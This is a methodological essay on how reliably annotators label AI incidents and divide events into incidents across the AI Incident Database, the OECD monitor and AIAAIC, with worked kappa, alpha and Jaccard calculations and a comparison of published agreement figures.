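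These figures describe an early batch. In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, about a quarter of the database. The AI Incident Database's GMF page gives counts for the most common labels but no newer total. The database has since grown, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 1,366 incidents in March 2026. If nobody had added GMF labels since 2024, the labels would cover about 14% of those incidents.

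Annotators probably agree most often about goals, since the GMF page lists only three incidents with a "potential" goal. Some causes are also fairly easy to observe from outside. For example, annotators marked "Misinformation Generation Hazard" as known in 36 incidents. Outsiders can rarely check labels that describe how a developer trained the system, such as "Limited Dataset" and "Underfitting", which are both among the five most common "potential" causes.

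Annotators who guess at a cause can still agree, because people with similar training may make the same guess. Machine learning researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labelled the first batch. Two of them could both choose "Limited Training Data" for a bad Arabic translation because that is a familiar weakness of translation systems, even if something else caused the error. Annotators from other backgrounds, whom Pittaras and McGregor hoped to recruit later, might agree with the first group less often without being less accurate.

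A correct label can also be too general to identify the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of two vehicle collisions that might both be labeled as distribution shift, meaning that road conditions differed from those in the training data. The collisions could still have had different triggers and involved different errors by the driving system. Annotators with only public reports could agree perfectly on the label and miss those differences.

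### A list of labels that grows during the work

GMF uses open tagging. Annotators began without a fixed list of goals, methods or failures, and they can add or modify labels. This suits a fast-moving technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods from before the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But they warn that constant revision makes older and newer labels hard to compare.

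If an annotator creates the category "Underfitting" while working on the thirtieth incident, it was not an option for the first 29, so its absence from them does not show that the annotator rejected it. Unless someone goes back over those incidents, a second annotator who starts later with the longer list will seem to disagree with the first. This also affects chance-corrected coefficients, because expected agreement is meaningful only if both annotators have the same set of categories.

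The names of causes can also change. The published example for incident 72 uses the label "Limited Training Data", while AIID's page lists "Limited Dataset" among the most common causes. These may be two names for the same cause, but a program that compares labels as text would count them as different.

Labels can also differ in how specific they are. The report on Facebook's new translation system mentions convolutional and recurrent neural networks, but the example uses the general label "Neural Network". If a second annotator entered the two designs separately and also chose "Distributional Learning", the annotators would share one label out of four, for a Jaccard index of 0.25, even though they had drawn compatible conclusions from the same sentence. GMF's labels were a flat list in this early version, with no links between general labels and their more specific forms. Pittaras and McGregor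 planned to organise them into a hierarchy later, which would let a researcher give credit for such near matches.

Time pressure may push annotators the other way, towards existing labels. Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when annotators created new labels, but only about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable ones were available. An annotator with many incidents to classify has a reason to accept an existing label that fits only roughly. That would make labels more uniform, but some unusual failures would be given familiar labels.

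### What happens when annotators see earlier labels

The workflow requires annotators to look at labels from similar incidents. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators labels from people with other expertise, so they would consider an incident from several sides. This makes sense if the aim is to produce the best possible label from little evidence. For example, an annotator who knows little about translation could learn from a specialist's rationale that systems often do badly on languages with little training data.

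The drawback is that annotators no longer judge independently. Suppose two annotators decide whether a cause applies to each of many incidents, and it applies to half of them. The second annotator initially judges alone. She then judges the incidents again after seeing the first annotator's answers, and copies a random half of them.

| Accuracy of first annotator | Accuracy of second, alone | Agreement, alone | Agreement after copying half | Accuracy of second after copying half |
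|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 79% | 70% |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | 79% | 75% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 79% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. In every row kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.58, or from "slight" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. The second annotator's accuracy stays the same in the first row, improves in the second and gets worse in the third. A researcher who saw only the rise in kappa could not tell which of these had happened.

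An early mistake can also spread through retrieval. If the first annotator to label a translation incident wrongly blames limited training data, the next one will find that label when searching for similar incidents and may repeat it. After a few repetitions, limited training data looks like a well-established cause of failures in translation systems, although every label was copied from one guess. AIID's Risk Checklists use GMF labels to retrieve incidents by goal, method or failure, so a developer could mistake the repeated labels for independent evidence.

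Pittaras and McGregor treat strong disagreement among annotators as a sign that the system and the causes of its failure are opaque and hard to diagnose. That is often plausible, though unclear label definitions or different names for the same cause would also produce disagreement. Their plan to show annotators each other's labels also makes disagreement a less reliable sign of opacity, since annotators may converge on a colleague's answer even when the cause is as opaque as before.

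Annotators could avoid much of this by recording a first answer before seeing anyone else's, then revising it with the earlier labels in view. The first answers would show how much annotators agree when working independently, and the revised ones could still benefit from shared expertise. Other researchers have kept annotators apart. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a second annotator classified 20 incidents without access to the author's labels, and in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers independently assigned failure categories to 874 AIID incidents.

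### Incidents without a technical failure

Before choosing a cause, an annotator has to decide whether GMF applies. The taxonomy covers technical failures, but Paeth and colleagues note that AIID also includes incidents where a system caused harm without a technical failure. They give the deepfakes in Turkey's 2023 presidential election as an example of malicious use. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake video of a politician has done what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues see the same difficulty with some harms to society as a whole, which can come from a system that works as designed.

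Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents, but it is less obvious where to draw the line. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" is one of GMF's technical failures, so an annotator could apply it to a deepfake, reasoning that a safer system would have refused the request. Another could leave the failure field empty because the system worked as intended. They might agree on every fact of the incident and disagree only about whether a missing safeguard is a technical failure.

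Incident 72 raises a similar question even though the translation was plainly wrong. An Arabic-speaking officer would probably have prevented the arrest by reading the post first, but none did. Hoffmann treats failures of human oversight separately from AI failures, but GMF's published causes for the incident concern only the software. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that incidents usually have several kinds of cause and planned to add other perspectives. Until annotators have labels for non-technical causes, two of them can agree on a technical cause even though only one thinks the police were mainly to blame.

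An empty field is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody has annotated the incident, that the annotator found no technical failure, or that she suspected one but could not identify it. How researchers count empty fields affects any agreement figure. Suppose two annotators consider 100 incidents. Both assign causes to 70, with an average Jaccard index of 0.5, both leave 10 empty, and only one assigns a cause to each of the other 20. The average is 0.50 over the 70 incidents that both labelled. It falls to 0.39 if the 20 that only one labelled are included as zeros and the shared blanks are left out, and is 0.45 if the 10 shared blanks also count as full agreement.

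An explicit "out of scope" label would remove some of this ambiguity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a collection of AI agent incidents, uses one for records outside its taxonomy of failure mechanisms. Annotators could still disagree about when to use the label, but researchers could measure that disagreement separately from disagreement about causes.

### No published agreement figure

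Pittaras and McGregor mention annotator agreement only as a possible quality threshold for later versions of the dataset, alongside the number of annotators and how well they link labels to passages. Neither their 2022 preprint nor the 2023 published version reports an agreement figure. Paeth and colleagues and the database's GMF page do not report one either. The share of "potential" labels does not measure agreement, because two annotators may choose the same cause when both are unsure and different causes when both are confident.

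In a useful test, a researcher would give several annotators the same reports and a fixed list of labels, with a separate answer for "out of scope". One group would work without seeing earlier labels and another would follow the full GMF workflow, to show how much retrieval changes agreement. The researcher would need to score agreement on goals, methods and causes separately. To test whether retrieval also improves accuracy, the researcher could choose incidents whose causes investigators later established, and give annotators only news reports published before those findings.

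## Disagreement about what counts as one incident

In an agreement test, annotators normally label a finished list of incident records, so someone has already decided which events and reports belong to each record. Given the same news articles, one editor might record a single incident and another might record five. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no settled answer on when an incident begins and ends, or on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

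### Cases that are hard to divide

Paeth and colleagues describe four difficulties that AIID's editors face, and a single incident can involve more than one of them.

Unclear timing is the main difficulty in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which AIID records as incident 101. It is unclear exactly when the tax authority started using the faulty parts of its algorithm, and it is hard to say when the harm ended because many children went into foster care. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or count the harm to each family separately, which would produce many thousands of incidents.

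The choice between one record and several also affects the labels. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may update the model or add safeguards during a long incident, and each version of the system can have its own technical faults. An annotator with one record for the whole scandal might list all of those faults together. If an editor had divided the scandal by period, the same annotator would list fewer faults for each record.

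Disinformation campaigns are also hard to divide into incidents. AIID has one record for the alleged use of generative AI by Kremlin-linked groups across Latin America, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Editors could write the narrower record because there was enough reporting on that video. Journalists often merge many events into one story and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

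The second difficulty is that the same system can fail repeatedly in similar ways. AIID has separate records for a Tesla that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pileup (incident 434) and for Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light (incident 145). But a single record, incident 711, covers a US regulator's investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Reports on such investigations often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart. A search for fatal Autopilot crashes could therefore return one record where a different editor would have created a dozen.

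Harm can also be spread so thinly over society that no individual victim is visible. In incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear whether those users were directly harmed, but they see a considerable danger to society if one accepts that polarising political discussion online is a harm. An editor who doesn't accept this might not count the case as an incident.

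Finally, editors may lack the facts they need to decide whether events belong to the same incident. For example, they may be unable to tell whether two crashes involved the same system. Some facts are not public, such as which version of a model a company was running. Others cannot be recovered because the deployer kept inadequate logs or someone destroyed them. Even complete logs may not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Mandatory reporting would help with the facts that are not public, but some uncertainty would remain.

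### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database (AIID) originally had only one category, incidents, and reports that did not qualify piled up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed adding issues and variants. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event that implicates an AI system, and an issue as an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected". A variant is an incident that has the same causes and systems as a known incident and involves similar harms.

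In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues give the example of a news story about altered street signs that can fool machine learning systems. The story does not describe an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. It would be an incident if someone altered a real sign and a car crashed as a result.

Deciding whether an incident has occurred is harder when a system is already in use. By November 2022 AIID had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using face recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Its editors had not created an incident record because they were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge another view, that the system's mere existence affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, which would mean an incident had already happened. But if the human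 guards would impose the same harms without the software, the case might fail AIID's requirement that the harm depend on an AI system. Editors could accept the reports as accurate and still disagree about whether there was an incident to label.

A variant is a repeat of a known incident. If the checkpoint system misidentified many people, the first known case would become the incident and each later one a variant. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category mainly to save labour, since each new incident takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification. They also wanted to collect many examples of inputs that had produced harm, for developers to use in safety tests. They proposed an identifier that adds a variant number to the incident number, so people could still cite a particular event.

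An editor who calls an event a variant has decided that it has a precedent, an earlier incident in which the same system failed for much the same reasons and caused similar harm. The editor decides this when the record is created, before anyone applies CSET's or GMF's labels, and has to judge the cause from the same incomplete news reports that make GMF labels uncertain. If the judgement is wrong, a new failure is filed under an old one, and a developer who counts incidents but ignores variants may overlook it.

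The absence of a variant link is much less informative. Variants must involve the same system, so if two companies' cars hit cyclists at dusk because they failed to detect them for the same reason, neither crash is a variant of the other. A reviewer looking for the same failure in any system would still count the earlier crash as a precedent.

### AIID's current boundary rules

Under the October 2026 edition of the guide by Atherton and McGregor, a later source about a known event usually joins the existing record even if it adds victims, corrects figures or announces a lawsuit. In their example, a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice belongs with the original incident.

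They have also loosened the definition of a variant since 2022, so that the causes now need to be only "substantially similar" rather than the same. If the system is unknown in either event, or the mechanisms differ substantially, they advise editors to link the two as related incidents instead. Editors may also give a repeated event its own incident number if treating it as a variant would obscure a distinct actor, place, institutional response or historical significance.

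These rules settle some of the cases above more firmly than others:

| Difficulty | Current rule | What editors still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that continues for years | Use the date on which harm first occurred, such as the earliest documented discriminatory decision | Whether separate harms belong to one episode |
| A coordinated campaign | Create one record for the campaign, and another for an event within it if that event is independently useful | Which events are useful enough |
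| A study of aggregate harm | Treat it as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events | Whether the pattern is itself a bounded episode |
| An unclear boundary | Do not guess; keep the report and ask for editorial review | The reviewer's decision |

Under the rule on campaigns, one event can legitimately appear twice, in its own record and in the record of a campaign. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link the two records, but someone who only counts search results would count the event twice. The rule on aggregate harm could also change the status of incident 348. An editor might now call it an issue, or keep it as an incident by arguing that YouTube's recommendations about one election form a bounded episode.

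The guide makes editors' decisions more consistent where it gives a definite answer, as it does for lawsuits, but phrases such as "substantially similar" and "independently useful" leave room for disagreement. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to briefly note any departure from the rules that affects an incident's boundary, which would at least let later readers see why a record covers what it does.

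### Human editing and automatic grouping

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software for much of this work. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compare it with AIID, using counts from around the middle of 2026:

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Submissions from contributors, mainly news articles | Clusters of news articles from a news intelligence platform |
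| Who selects incidents | Human editors | Language models |
| Later coverage of the same event | Editors add it to the existing record | Articles more than four days apart may become separate entries |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is similar to an AIID issue. The four-day limit comes from the monitor's rolling processing window. If a newspaper reported the blocked ambulance and the regulator announced its investigation three weeks later, AIID's editors would keep one incident, while the OECD monitor could list two. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to affect the monitor's counts noticeably, because coverage of an incident often continues for months or years.

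They saw the effect of duplicates when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. Among US entries in the OECD monitor for 2025, they found 77 full matches. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a general pattern). They do not say how many of the 77 were duplicates and how many were composites, so the drop cannot be attributed to the four-day window alone.

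AIID returned 12 matches for the same year: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composites. This smaller set contained twice as many individual cases as the OECD set, even though Mengesha and colleagues had already filtered the OECD entries by country, type of system and type of harm. The 12 AIID records covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations in total, nearly all of them from two composites. In both databases, the number of records is a poor measure of how many times a failure occurred.

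Human editing avoids the fixed window, but it depends on an editor recognising that an article concerns a known event. AIID also sometimes combines closely related events under one title when journalists cover them as a single story. Its count is lower partly because it draws on fewer articles, having received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. The difference between its count of 1,460 and the OECD monitor's 9,218 therefore does not measure how much more finely the monitor divides events.

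### Merging three databases

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had to reconcile these approaches in *Whose Risks Count?*, which used AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor to examine whether companies had warned investors about the types of risk behind AI incidents. They ended up with 9,001 incidents, of which 1,901 involved companies with suitable US securities filings from before and after the incident.

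They merged the records in several steps:

1. They pooled records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. A language model screened the remaining OECD entries and dropped those without an actual harm in which AI played a part.
3. Software formed clusters of records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other.
4. The model divided each cluster into incidents. It could not merge two records from AIID or AIAAIC at this stage, because human editors had already separated them.
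5. The model then compared similar pairs of AIID and AIAAIC records, along with pairs of groups that the clustering might have split by mistake. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, two more runs checked the verdict without seeing the first, and the majority decided.

The model was instructed to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge erases an incident. The extra runs also favoured separation, since they rechecked only the pairs that the model had first judged to be the same. This is sensible for a study that wants to keep every incident, but less helpful for someone counting precedents, because a duplicate looks like a second occurrence of the failure.

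The 45-day limit is longer than the OECD monitor's four days, but it could still separate records of the same incident. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. A record dated by the harm and another dated by later press coverage could easily fall into different clusters. Shared article links and the later comparison of pairs would catch some of these cases.

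The choice of incident date also affected the study's results. When Allmendinger and colleagues dated every incident by its database record, 106 more incidents counted as risks that a company had already disclosed, because the later date allowed filings made after the harm began to count as prior disclosures. The share of incidents whose risk type the companies never disclosed fell only from 50% to 47%, so the main finding held.

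Allmendinger and colleagues report high agreement on the labels but give no agreement figure for the merging. They also do not report how often the three runs disagreed about a pair, and none of their five robustness checks groups the records differently. Even that rate of disagreement would show only how consistent one model is with itself. A human editor might divide the same records in another way.

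### Why kappa on a fixed list misses this disagreement

For each incident in that study, every coder received the same packet containing all the records and articles. The coders could therefore disagree about the type of risk or the company responsible, but not about whether the packet contained one incident or two. A kappa calculated from their labels measures agreement only on incidents that someone else has already separated.

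Suppose two editors receive ten reports about a car's driver-assistance system. Four concern one crash, three concern a second, two concern a third, and the last is a regulator's notice about all three crashes. The first editor creates four records, one for each crash and one for the notice. The second editor creates only two, because she treats the second and third crashes as a single incident and adds the notice to the record of the first crash. Both might label every record as an unintentional, post-deployment failure, in which case they would agree on the labels even though the first editor counted twice as many incidents.

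A researcher can measure this disagreement by taking every pair of reports and asking whether each editor put them in the same incident. Ten reports make 45 pairs:

| | Second editor: same incident | Second editor: different incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First editor: same incident | 10 | 0 |
| First editor: different incidents | 10 | 25 |

The editors agree on 35 of the 45 pairs, or 78%. Chance agreement is 53%, which gives a kappa of 0.53. Kappa calculated on pairs equals the adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of how closely two groupings match.

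Duplicates can also distort the agreement figure for labels. If two annotators agree on 35 of 50 incidents, their agreement is 70%. If the database had split one of those 35, a heavily reported event, into 11 entries, they would agree on 45 of 60 entries, or 75%, without being any more reliable. The larger number of entries would also make the confidence interval too narrow, because the 11 entries are not independent.

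A test of how consistently editors group reports into incidents needs carefully chosen reports. A thousand reports make 499,500 pairs, nearly all of which would concern plainly unrelated events, so percentage agreement would be close to 100% however the editors handled the difficult pairs. A more informative sample would contain reports about the same system or company from a limited period, including reports of later lawsuits and articles that cover several events.

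## Agreement figures in studies coded by their own authors

Most published agreement figures for AI incidents come from researchers who labelled the incidents under a scheme they had written. Two studies report averages of 0.94. A 2026 study of incidents involving children reports 0.67 for failure modes and 0.58 for a flag that marks unconfirmed harm. These figures are not directly comparable because the researchers asked different questions and prepared their annotators differently. But they show where annotators from a single team disagreed even though they knew the scheme well.

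### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, annotators chose one category of harm to the child, one of wider harm to society, and one primary failure mode (the technical, organisational or human failure most directly involved in the harm). They added a worst-case flag when they could not confirm from the reports that the harm had fully happened.

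Two team members labelled the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements through discussion. To measure agreement, Jiao and colleagues drew a random sample of 150 incidents and compared the labels from before the discussion:

| Label | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

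The published label counts allow a rough estimate of how many incidents the annotators agreed on. If both annotators used the failure modes in about the same proportions as the final dataset, they would have matched by chance on about 18% of incidents. An alpha of 0.67 then means they matched on about 73%, or 109 of the 150. The same calculation for harm gives about 80%, or 120 incidents. Agreement on the flag is harder to estimate, because kappa depends on how often the annotators used it. A kappa of 0.58 would mean 79% agreement if they flagged half the incidents and 92% if they flagged a tenth.

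On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.64 to 0.82 for harm and 0.58 to 0.76 for failure modes. They overlap too much for the study to establish that failure modes were harder to agree on than harm.

Jiao and colleagues name two pairs of failure modes that the annotators found especially hard to separate. One pair is contextual norm violation and governance noncompliance. Their example of contextual norm violation is Snap's chatbot, which discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. For governance noncompliance, they cite Amazon, which kept children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them. Many incidents fit both descriptions, since laws that protect children often enforce what people already expect. If a regulator had fined Snap over the chatbot, an annotator could reasonably have chosen governance noncompliance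 instead.

The other pair is improper use and malicious use, which differ mainly in the user's intent. A news report may describe exactly what a teenager did with an image generator without establishing whether he meant to hurt anyone.

Allowing only one failure mode per incident also makes agreement harder. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues label this a robustness failure, but they also write that the model's error was ordinary and that the escalation procedure made the incident severe. A second annotator who fully agreed with that account could have chosen inadequate oversight instead.

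Some harm categories also overlap. The codebook lists an Alexa device that dares a child to touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but a toy that tells a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm. An annotator could use the codebook to support either label for a similar incident.

Annotators could also leave the harm to the child unlabelled when the reporting gave too little detail, as in 112 of the final records. If Jiao and colleagues treated blanks as missing data, alpha would have excluded any incident that only one of the two annotators labelled, so disagreements over whether a report was good enough to label would not have lowered the 0.73.

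They treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional because agreement on failure modes was 0.67, below Krippendorff's 0.80 standard for firm conclusions. They call the 0.73 agreement on harm acceptable, but it is also below 0.80, so by the standard they cite, the harm findings are tentative too.

The study's conclusion that failures of deployment, governance and use outnumber technical failures of the model is more reliable than its ranking of individual failure modes. The study groups failure modes into four families, and each of the two pairs of failure modes that annotators confused falls within a single family. If annotators swapped the labels contextual norm violation (398 incidents) and governance noncompliance (227), the ranking could change, but the total for their family would not.

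### An unstated setting in the alpha calculation

Failure modes have no order, so alpha should assign the same distance to every pair of different labels. Jiao and colleagues report that the Python package they used converted the labels to numeric codes, but they do not name the distance they used. An article on *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for another programming language, lists the usual options as nominal (for unordered categories), ordinal, interval and ratio.

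The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose annotators sort 90 incidents into three failure modes, and each mode makes up a third of all labels. The annotators agree on 66 incidents and confuse the same two failure modes on the other 24.

| Distance | Codes of the confused pair | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any | 0.60 |
| Interval (squared difference) | 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| Interval (squared difference) | 1 and 3 | 0.20 |

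With the interval distance, alpha depends on an arbitrary numbering of the categories. Jiao and colleagues describe the variables as categorical, which calls for the nominal distance, but they do not explicitly confirm that they used it. The estimates above of 109 and 120 matching incidents assume that they did. They have published a codebook and validation materials, so another researcher may be able to check which distance they used. This uncertainty does not affect the kappa of 0.58.

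### Two studies with an average of 0.94

In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, Wei and Zhou (2022) labelled 150 incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database. They began without fixed categories and ended with 13 application areas, such as autonomous driving, and eight ethical issues, such as privacy. Both authors coded independently, and alpha averaged 0.94 over the 21 categories.

Twelve of the 21 categories had an alpha of 1.00, but some of these were tiny. AI games, smart homes and AI education had two incidents each, yet each counts as much towards the average as service robots, which had 31. Agreement was also very weak in one category, "AI recruitment", which the average doesn't show. Wei and Zhou give its alpha as 0.43 in their text and 0.44 in their table. One of them had filed automated dismissals of employees under recruitment, while the other thought they belonged under "AI supervision",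 where alpha was 0.79.

A few incidents can produce a value this low. Suppose one author filed ten incidents under recruitment and the other filed only three of those ten there. They would agree on 143 of the 150 incidents, or 95%, but alpha would be 0.44. Overall agreement was probably high, as the average suggests. But someone building software for dismissing employees who searched "AI recruitment" for earlier failures would have found them under one author's labels and missed them under the other's. Wei and Zhou based their published results on the first author's coding.

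It is also unclear when they measured agreement. They met regularly to refine the coding and report that they reached high agreement "in the end". The two coders started without categories and could not have arrived at the same 21 without talking to each other, so they must have had at least some discussion before assigning the labels they compared.

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is clearer about when agreement was measured. The researchers marked 321 privacy incidents from AIAAIC for any of 12 risks, such as surveillance or the exposure of intimate information. The first author developed the codebook on 132 incidents. A second author trained with it, coded the same 132 independently, and then discussed disagreements with the first until they agreed on every code. After that, they measured agreement on 65 further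 incidents that each coded alone.

Kappa averaged 0.94. It was lowest for secondary use of data (0.84), aggregation (0.87) and surveillance (0.88), and five risks had a kappa of 1.00. But perfect agreement on a rare risk can depend on very few incidents. If a risk appears in three of 65 incidents and one annotator misses one of them, kappa falls from 1.00 to 0.79.

Lee and colleagues also reduced the scope for disagreement when they built their categories. They drew on an older legal taxonomy that separates appropriation, the use of someone's identity for another's purposes, from distortion, the spread of false information about a person. Appropriation and distortion always occurred together in their incidents, so they merged the two categories. This is sensible for a taxonomy based on real cases, and it means that no annotator had to tell the two apart.

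Lee and colleagues report no agreement figure for their main finding, that AI created or worsened the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (92.8%). They reached that judgement by discussing every incident together. The kappa of 0.94 measures agreement on which privacy risk was present, so it does not show how often two people working alone would agree that AI had created or worsened it. That is arguably harder to judge, since it requires a view of what would have happened without AI.

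Lee and colleagues' selection of incidents allows a rare comparison between a database's own labels and the judgement of outside researchers. AIAAIC had tagged 364 of its 1,049 cases with "privacy issues". Lee and colleagues removed 54 of these, 21 because AI was not involved and 33 because they saw no privacy risk to users. They then checked a random sample of 69 of the 685 untagged cases and found privacy risks in 11.

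If that 16% holds for all the untagged cases, about 109 of them involved a privacy risk, and a search by tag would find only about three quarters of the relevant incidents. With a sample of 69, the true share found could be from about 63% to 83%. Part of the gap must come from different definitions, because AIAAIC's tag records whether people or the media raised privacy concerns, while Lee and colleagues looked for the risk itself.

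### Smaller tests

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, tested a taxonomy for AI security incidents, in which someone compromises an AI system and harm follows. Two authors first tried it on 16 incidents and revised its questions. Three authors then tagged five incidents with the new version. Agreement among the three, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident, with a mean of 0.71.

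Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but five incidents are too few to show much about agreement on others. They also do not specify how they calculated the Jaccard index for three people, and different methods can give different results. If three people choose the labels {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}, each pair shares two labels out of four, so the average pairwise index is 0.50. All three share only one label out of four, so the joint index is 0.25.

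Bieringer and colleagues disagreed most on the fields for classifying harm. They attribute this to differences in experience, since two of the three authors had much less background in the subject than the third, and they conclude that annotators need guidelines. They also had trouble with the field for recording whether the same incident could happen to other AI systems. Someone looking for a precedent would have a similar question, but Bieringer and colleagues know of no established procedure for answering it.

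Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious outages and slowdowns in Microsoft's service for running language models, which are a different kind of incident. They sorted the causes into four broad categories covering infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two raters tried a draft rulebook on about 20% of the incidents and revised it. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. The team then drew 31 incidents at random and had them labelled again, independently of the first labels.

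The study reports about 90% agreement on 31 incidents and a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). The two figures do not quite match. If the 31 incidents had the same mix of causes as the full dataset, 28 matches (90%) would give a kappa of about 0.83 and 29 (94%) would give 0.89, so in a sample this small, one incident changes kappa by about 0.06.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,256 incidents in the AI Incident Database by whether they happened at work. Two researchers independently judged the same 100 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.79. If about 23% of those incidents happened at work, as in the study's final count for the full database, the two researchers agreed on about 93 of the 100.

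De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues compared a language model's answers with their own consensus labels and found a kappa of 0.66. After studying the model's errors, they revised its instructions and ran it again on the same 100 incidents, which raised kappa to 0.85. They note that this exceeds the 0.79 between the two researchers, but the difference amounts to about two incidents. Unlike the model, the researchers also had no second attempt after their mistakes were studied. Testing on new incidents would give a fairer estimate of how well the revised instructions work.

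### The figures side by side

| Study | Annotators | Incidents compared | Preparation | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two team members | 150 of 1,331 | Pilot coding | Alpha 0.73 (harm), 0.67 (failure mode); kappa 0.58 (worst-case flag) | Before discussion |
| Wei and Zhou | Two authors | 150 | Categories developed during coding | Average alpha 0.94; lowest 0.43 or 0.44 | Unclear |
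| Lee and colleagues | Two authors | 65 of 321 | 132 other incidents, discussed until they agreed | Average kappa 0.94; lowest 0.84 | Independent, after training |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Three authors | 5 | Earlier trial on 16 incidents | Mean Jaccard 0.71 | Not stated |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | 31 of 156 | Pilot on about 20% of incidents | Kappa 0.89 | Before consensus |
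| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Two researchers | 100 of 1,256 | None reported | Kappa 0.79 | Before consensus |

Several of these teams measured agreement before they settled on final labels, and the two reviewers in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) worked in the same order. How well the coefficient reflects the reliability of the published labels depends on who produced them. In the privacy study, one person coded the last 124 incidents alone, so a kappa between individuals is the right guide to how reliable those labels are. Jiao and colleagues published labels that two people had discussed. Those may be more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 suggests, although nobody has tested whether a second pair of annotators would reach the same consensus.

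### Training and authorship

People who write a codebook should find it easier to apply than other people do. This probably raises all the figures in the table, but it cannot explain much of the difference between them, because nearly all the annotators belonged to the team that ran the study. Wei and Zhou averaged 0.94 on categories they had devised. The annotators of the incidents involving children also belonged to the study team, but reached 0.67 on failure modes.

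Training varied more. The second annotator in the privacy study worked through 132 incidents before the test, twice as many as the test contained. This very likely helped, but we don't know how much, because Lee and colleagues do not report how often the second annotator matched the first author on those incidents before they discussed them. That figure would be closer to the agreement a newcomer with a copy of the codebook could expect.

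Part of the gain from training may not carry over to other users. Two people who discuss 132 incidents will settle many small questions, such as whether a doorbell camera that films a neighbour counts as surveillance or intrusion, and they will not record every answer in the codebook.

The test incidents also need to be new to the annotators. Lee and colleagues met this condition by using 65 incidents from outside the training set. Wei and Zhou measured agreement on the same 150 incidents they had used to develop their categories. At Microsoft, unless the team excluded the pilot incidents, a random draw of 31 from all 156 would include, on average, about six that the pilot raters had already argued over.

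One study, *Evaluation Blindness*, which sorts production failures into six classes, used a second annotator who was not its author. The author discloses that this annotator had written a paper on production failures that the study cites. This annotator therefore knows far more about the subject than most people who would use the taxonomy. The sample was also only 20 incidents. Even if two annotators agreed on all 20, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%.

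### Broad and narrow categories

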